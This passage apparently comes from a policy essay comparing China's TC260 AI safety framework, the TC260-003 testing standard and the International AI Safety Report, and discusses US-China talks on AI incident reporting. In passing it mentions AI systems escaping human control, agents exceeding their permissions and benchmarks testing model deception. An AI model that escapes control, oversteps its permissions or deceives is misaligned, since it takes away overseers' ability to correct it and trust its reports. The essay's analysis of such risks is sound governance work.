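The middle column is partly inference, because TC260 addresses its technical measures to developers, providers and users together. TC260 itself recognised the first weak point when it warned in version 2.0, as China Daily reported, that extremists could exploit models with document search. Cleaning a model's training data does not remove documents that the model could find by searching the internet.

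For AI that escapes human control, the table in version 1.0 lists only one technical measure, emergency controls for systems in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. The break-ins of 2026 began in a developer's laboratory, which is not obviously in one of those sectors.

Version 3.0 spreads responsibility more widely. According to CCTV, government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry bodies could collect case studies and pass incident notices to the organisations that use AI. Tang's suggestion would help with the last weak point in the table, since a provider that learns how someone misused a rival's product knows what to look for in its own.

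### The same risk in the Report

The International AI Safety Report starts from the question of how much difference AI makes to someone who wants to build a weapon, which TC260 does not raise. TC260's Framework 1.0 states that AI can "greatly" reduce the skill that non-experts need. The Report's evidence, from virology tests and laboratory studies, is mixed. The Report also says that several developers added safeguards before releasing new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

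The Report describes possible safeguards based on the evidence, but no one is required to adopt them. For example, an official can learn from its discussion of synthetic DNA orders what a rule on them might achieve, but still has to decide whether to write one.

Experts disagree about who benefits most from AI, and the answer affects how well TC260's request to limit services according to the user's situation would work. If AI mainly helps novices, a provider can reduce the danger by giving detailed chemistry only to people with a professional reason to ask. If it mainly makes trained people faster, that check lets through the users who worry the experts most, because a trained chemist with bad intentions has genuine credentials. Version 1.0 of the framework contains nothing that would alert a provider to this difference.

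Suppose a firm sells an AI assistant to chemical laboratories. Its compliance officer could use the Framework to list measures to take within a day, but would not learn from it whether the assistant gives a novice real help, which tests could show this, or how far to trust the results. The officer could learn much of that from the Report, but would not get a list of measures. A careful firm would need both documents, since it is possible to follow the Framework's measures on paper without ever testing whether they work.

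### The list that Chinese companies have to satisfy

Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes Chinese AI policy as a set of layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The Framework belongs at the voluntary end. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, is also voluntary on paper, since "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024.

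The standard, TC260-003, has practical force because of a regulation. China's 2023 interim measures require a company whose public AI service could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, and TC260 wrote the standard to set out what that assessment should check. A company can ignore the Framework without immediate consequences, but it cannot lawfully launch its service if it fails the assessment.

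TC260-003 divides its 31 risks into five groups:

| Group in TC260-003 | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, extremism, pornography, false information |
| Discriminatory content | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, leaks of business secrets, monopolistic conduct |
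| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation, likeness, privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of special services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine |

The tests give these groups different weights. A company must write at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Testers then put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so that a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

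The standard has clear counterparts to the Framework's entries on bias, infringement, privacy, invented facts and illegal content. It also includes monopolistic conduct, which has no entry in Framework 1.0. But it has no group for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control or lost jobs. A tester could mark a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent as illegal content, but the standard does not require the company to write any test questions about nerve agents. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, likewise says that China's first national standards on AI security concentrate on current harms and leave emerging frontier risks aside.

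The thresholds also suit some risks better than others. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, or after answering 15 of 300 questions it should have refused. That may be tolerable for tactless or inaccurate replies, because each one does limited damage. The thresholds would work poorly for weapons, where one complete and correct answer to the wrong person could matter more than all the refusals. If TC260 moved its weapons entry into the standard, it would have to change the testing method as well as the list.

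China's binding AI rules cover more than political content. In 2026 China also regulated companion chatbots, and AI Safety in China reports that the rules ban AI partners for minors while encouraging companion services in principle. Emotional dependence, a risk to users' welfare, entered TC260's Framework only in version 2.0 and has since become the subject of a binding rule, which weapons misuse has not yet.

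### Rival readings of Chinese priorities

Sheehan and Singer read 2.0 as a sign that Chinese experts and officials are increasingly concerned about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes in that edition. But they judge that China still gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its dangers "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its talk of safety has so far been mostly symbolic.

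Events in September 2026 seem to support a more sceptical view. Dario Amodei, head of the US developer Anthropic, had proposed a worldwide slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, with China's cooperation. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, issued a rebuke on 14 September (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). On the same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework, which warns that AI may be starting to accelerate its own development.

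These two statements can be reconciled. Amodei's essay described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian regimes, so a Chinese official had reason to reject the proposal regardless of their view of the danger. In *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms and that Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. The US government did not want a slowdown either. Lee reports that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that this was China's position too.

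A government can also fear loss of control and see no need to stop, if it believes that good rules will prevent that loss. TC260 takes this approach in 3.0. Its first principle recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new technology under supervision and are allowed to make mistakes, and its second promises governance that keeps pace with the technology. Sheehan and Singer describe a similar hope, that standards and model tests will provide guardrails without burdensome regulation. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the tests, and Sheehan and Singer note that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind that of the United States.

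Chinese institutions also disagree. AI Safety in China describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepts loss of control over very advanced AI as a risk but gives it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. This may be the most accurate description of 2026, since it explains why sources that are all close to the government disagree.

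DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference, points out that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Counting how often Chinese documents mention control would therefore overstate concern about runaway AI. Xi's explicit use of "loss of control" was newer, and the commentators take it to mean AI systems that go wrong.

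Other evidence is similarly easy to overread. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal for how China could prepare for AI catastrophes, notes that the 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. The paper concludes that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The plan does show that officials want a procedure ready, but an "AI security incident" could also be a large data leak or a failed payment system, so an official could list it without expecting any deaths.

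### Does a risk's place in a list show its priority?

The layout of 3.0 is an inconsistent guide to its priorities. In the Chinese text, derivative risks, the group that includes escape from human control, take up about two of the 11 pages on risks and about one of the six pages on countermeasures, so by length they would be the lowest priority. The order of topics doesn't settle the question, because preventing loss of control is the last of the five principles, but in 2.0 human control came first in the appendix on trustworthy AI.

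The length of a passage probably reflects how much there is to specify. A robot has sensors, motors and people standing near it, and each suggests a separate precaution. People know much less about how to stop a system that is trying to avoid being stopped, so an honest passage on that subject may be short. A committee that writes cybersecurity standards will also write more about permissions and software components than about employment, because its members know more about them. Bengio and colleagues explicitly warn readers of the Report against inferring a risk's importance from the length of its treatment.

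Pre-launch requirements for companies, and the consequences of failing to meet them, are better evidence of priority. A published record of refused registrations, with reasons, would reveal more about the regulator's concerns than another edition of the Framework. Data on spending for tests and for staff who can run them would also help. Judged by pre-launch requirements, illegal and discriminatory content ranks well ahead of other risks. Protection of minors from companion chatbots now ranks alongside it, while weapons and loss of control are still covered only by voluntary guidance.

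There are early signs that this could change. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a second version of its safety benchmark. The first version covered content, resistance to attacks, and applications. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the second adds tests of "frontier safety" that cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The benchmark shows that a state body can run such tests, although a different ministry is responsible for it and companies do not have to pass it to register. The newsletter suggests watching whether TC260's working group on AI safety updates its map of standards. If frontier tests appeared there and then in the registration rules, that would be much stronger evidence of change than any passage in the Framework.

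In September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. A year later the regulator's tone had changed, at least in public. The newsletter reported in a headline on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. If a new edition of the incident guidelines named either risk, that would show the concern had reached the people who handle emergencies.

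### What shared entries allow, and what the categories obstruct

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and to set up a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. Lee lists these as the summit's two results on AI and adds that neither side agreed to slow anything down. A few days earlier, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a system of safety notifications to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails during these talks.

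Mismatched categories could do the most harm in an incident channel. If the two sides agreed to notify each other of any "loss of control", a Chinese official could reasonably report an agent that had exceeded its permissions, because *shikong* covers such cases. An American official who used the Report's definition might report nothing until a system was almost impossible to stop. The Chinese side would then think the Americans were hiding incidents, and the Americans would think the Chinese were raising false alarms.

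A form that recorded the facts first would avoid most of this. It could cover what the system did, whether anybody had authorised it, whose computers it reached, whether it was still running and how people had stopped it. Each government could then classify the event by its own scheme. Doctors in countries with different health systems already exchange useful outbreak reports in much the same way, describing symptoms before they agree on a cause.

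Common tests need even less agreement on categories. The two lists match fully on cyberattacks, and both cover biological and chemical weapons, so laboratories in Shanghai and London could give a model the same tasks and compare the scores, whatever headings they used in their reports. Sharing the tests is harder, because good questions about weapons are themselves dangerous, and a rival can learn what to improve from a test of how well a model breaks into software. The partners could begin with the harmless substitute tasks that researchers already use, and exchange methods and scores before exchanging questions.

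Misuse by terrorists and criminals is the most promising subject for talks between China and the United States, because neither government has to accuse the other. CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, discussed it in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in February 2026, and published a collection of essays the following month. One essay is about whether the two countries can curb the danger together, and another is about where their perceptions of it differ. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the Hürriyet Daily News article *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks a biological weapon made by terrorists or criminals with AI could be catastrophic for both countries, but that China has little willingness to make robust international commitments on AI safety and keep them.

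Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), says that Beijing used meetings under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States, and often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. Hart would judge the new talks by whether technical experts attend. That is a sensible test, and the Framework helps identify the relevant experts. They are the people who write TC260's standards or run the benchmark tests, since they could change what Chinese companies have to do.

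Attendance will not be enough if nobody can act on the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up action, and that otherwise an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". In China, these tasks are split between bodies under at least two ministries. The two governments also cannot simply adopt the Report's categories as neutral ground, because the United States had no nominee on the 2026 panel, and Lim describes Beijing as wanting an equal seat where countries set AI standards.

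Some of TC260's entries would prevent the US and China from agreeing on a joint list of AI risks. Each government could easily accuse the other of what TC260 calls "cognitive warfare". A US delegation could hardly sign a list that included the supply-chain entry on export controls, because that would name its own chip policy as a risk. It could still agree with TC260's experts on how to test a model for weapons knowledge without discussing that entry.
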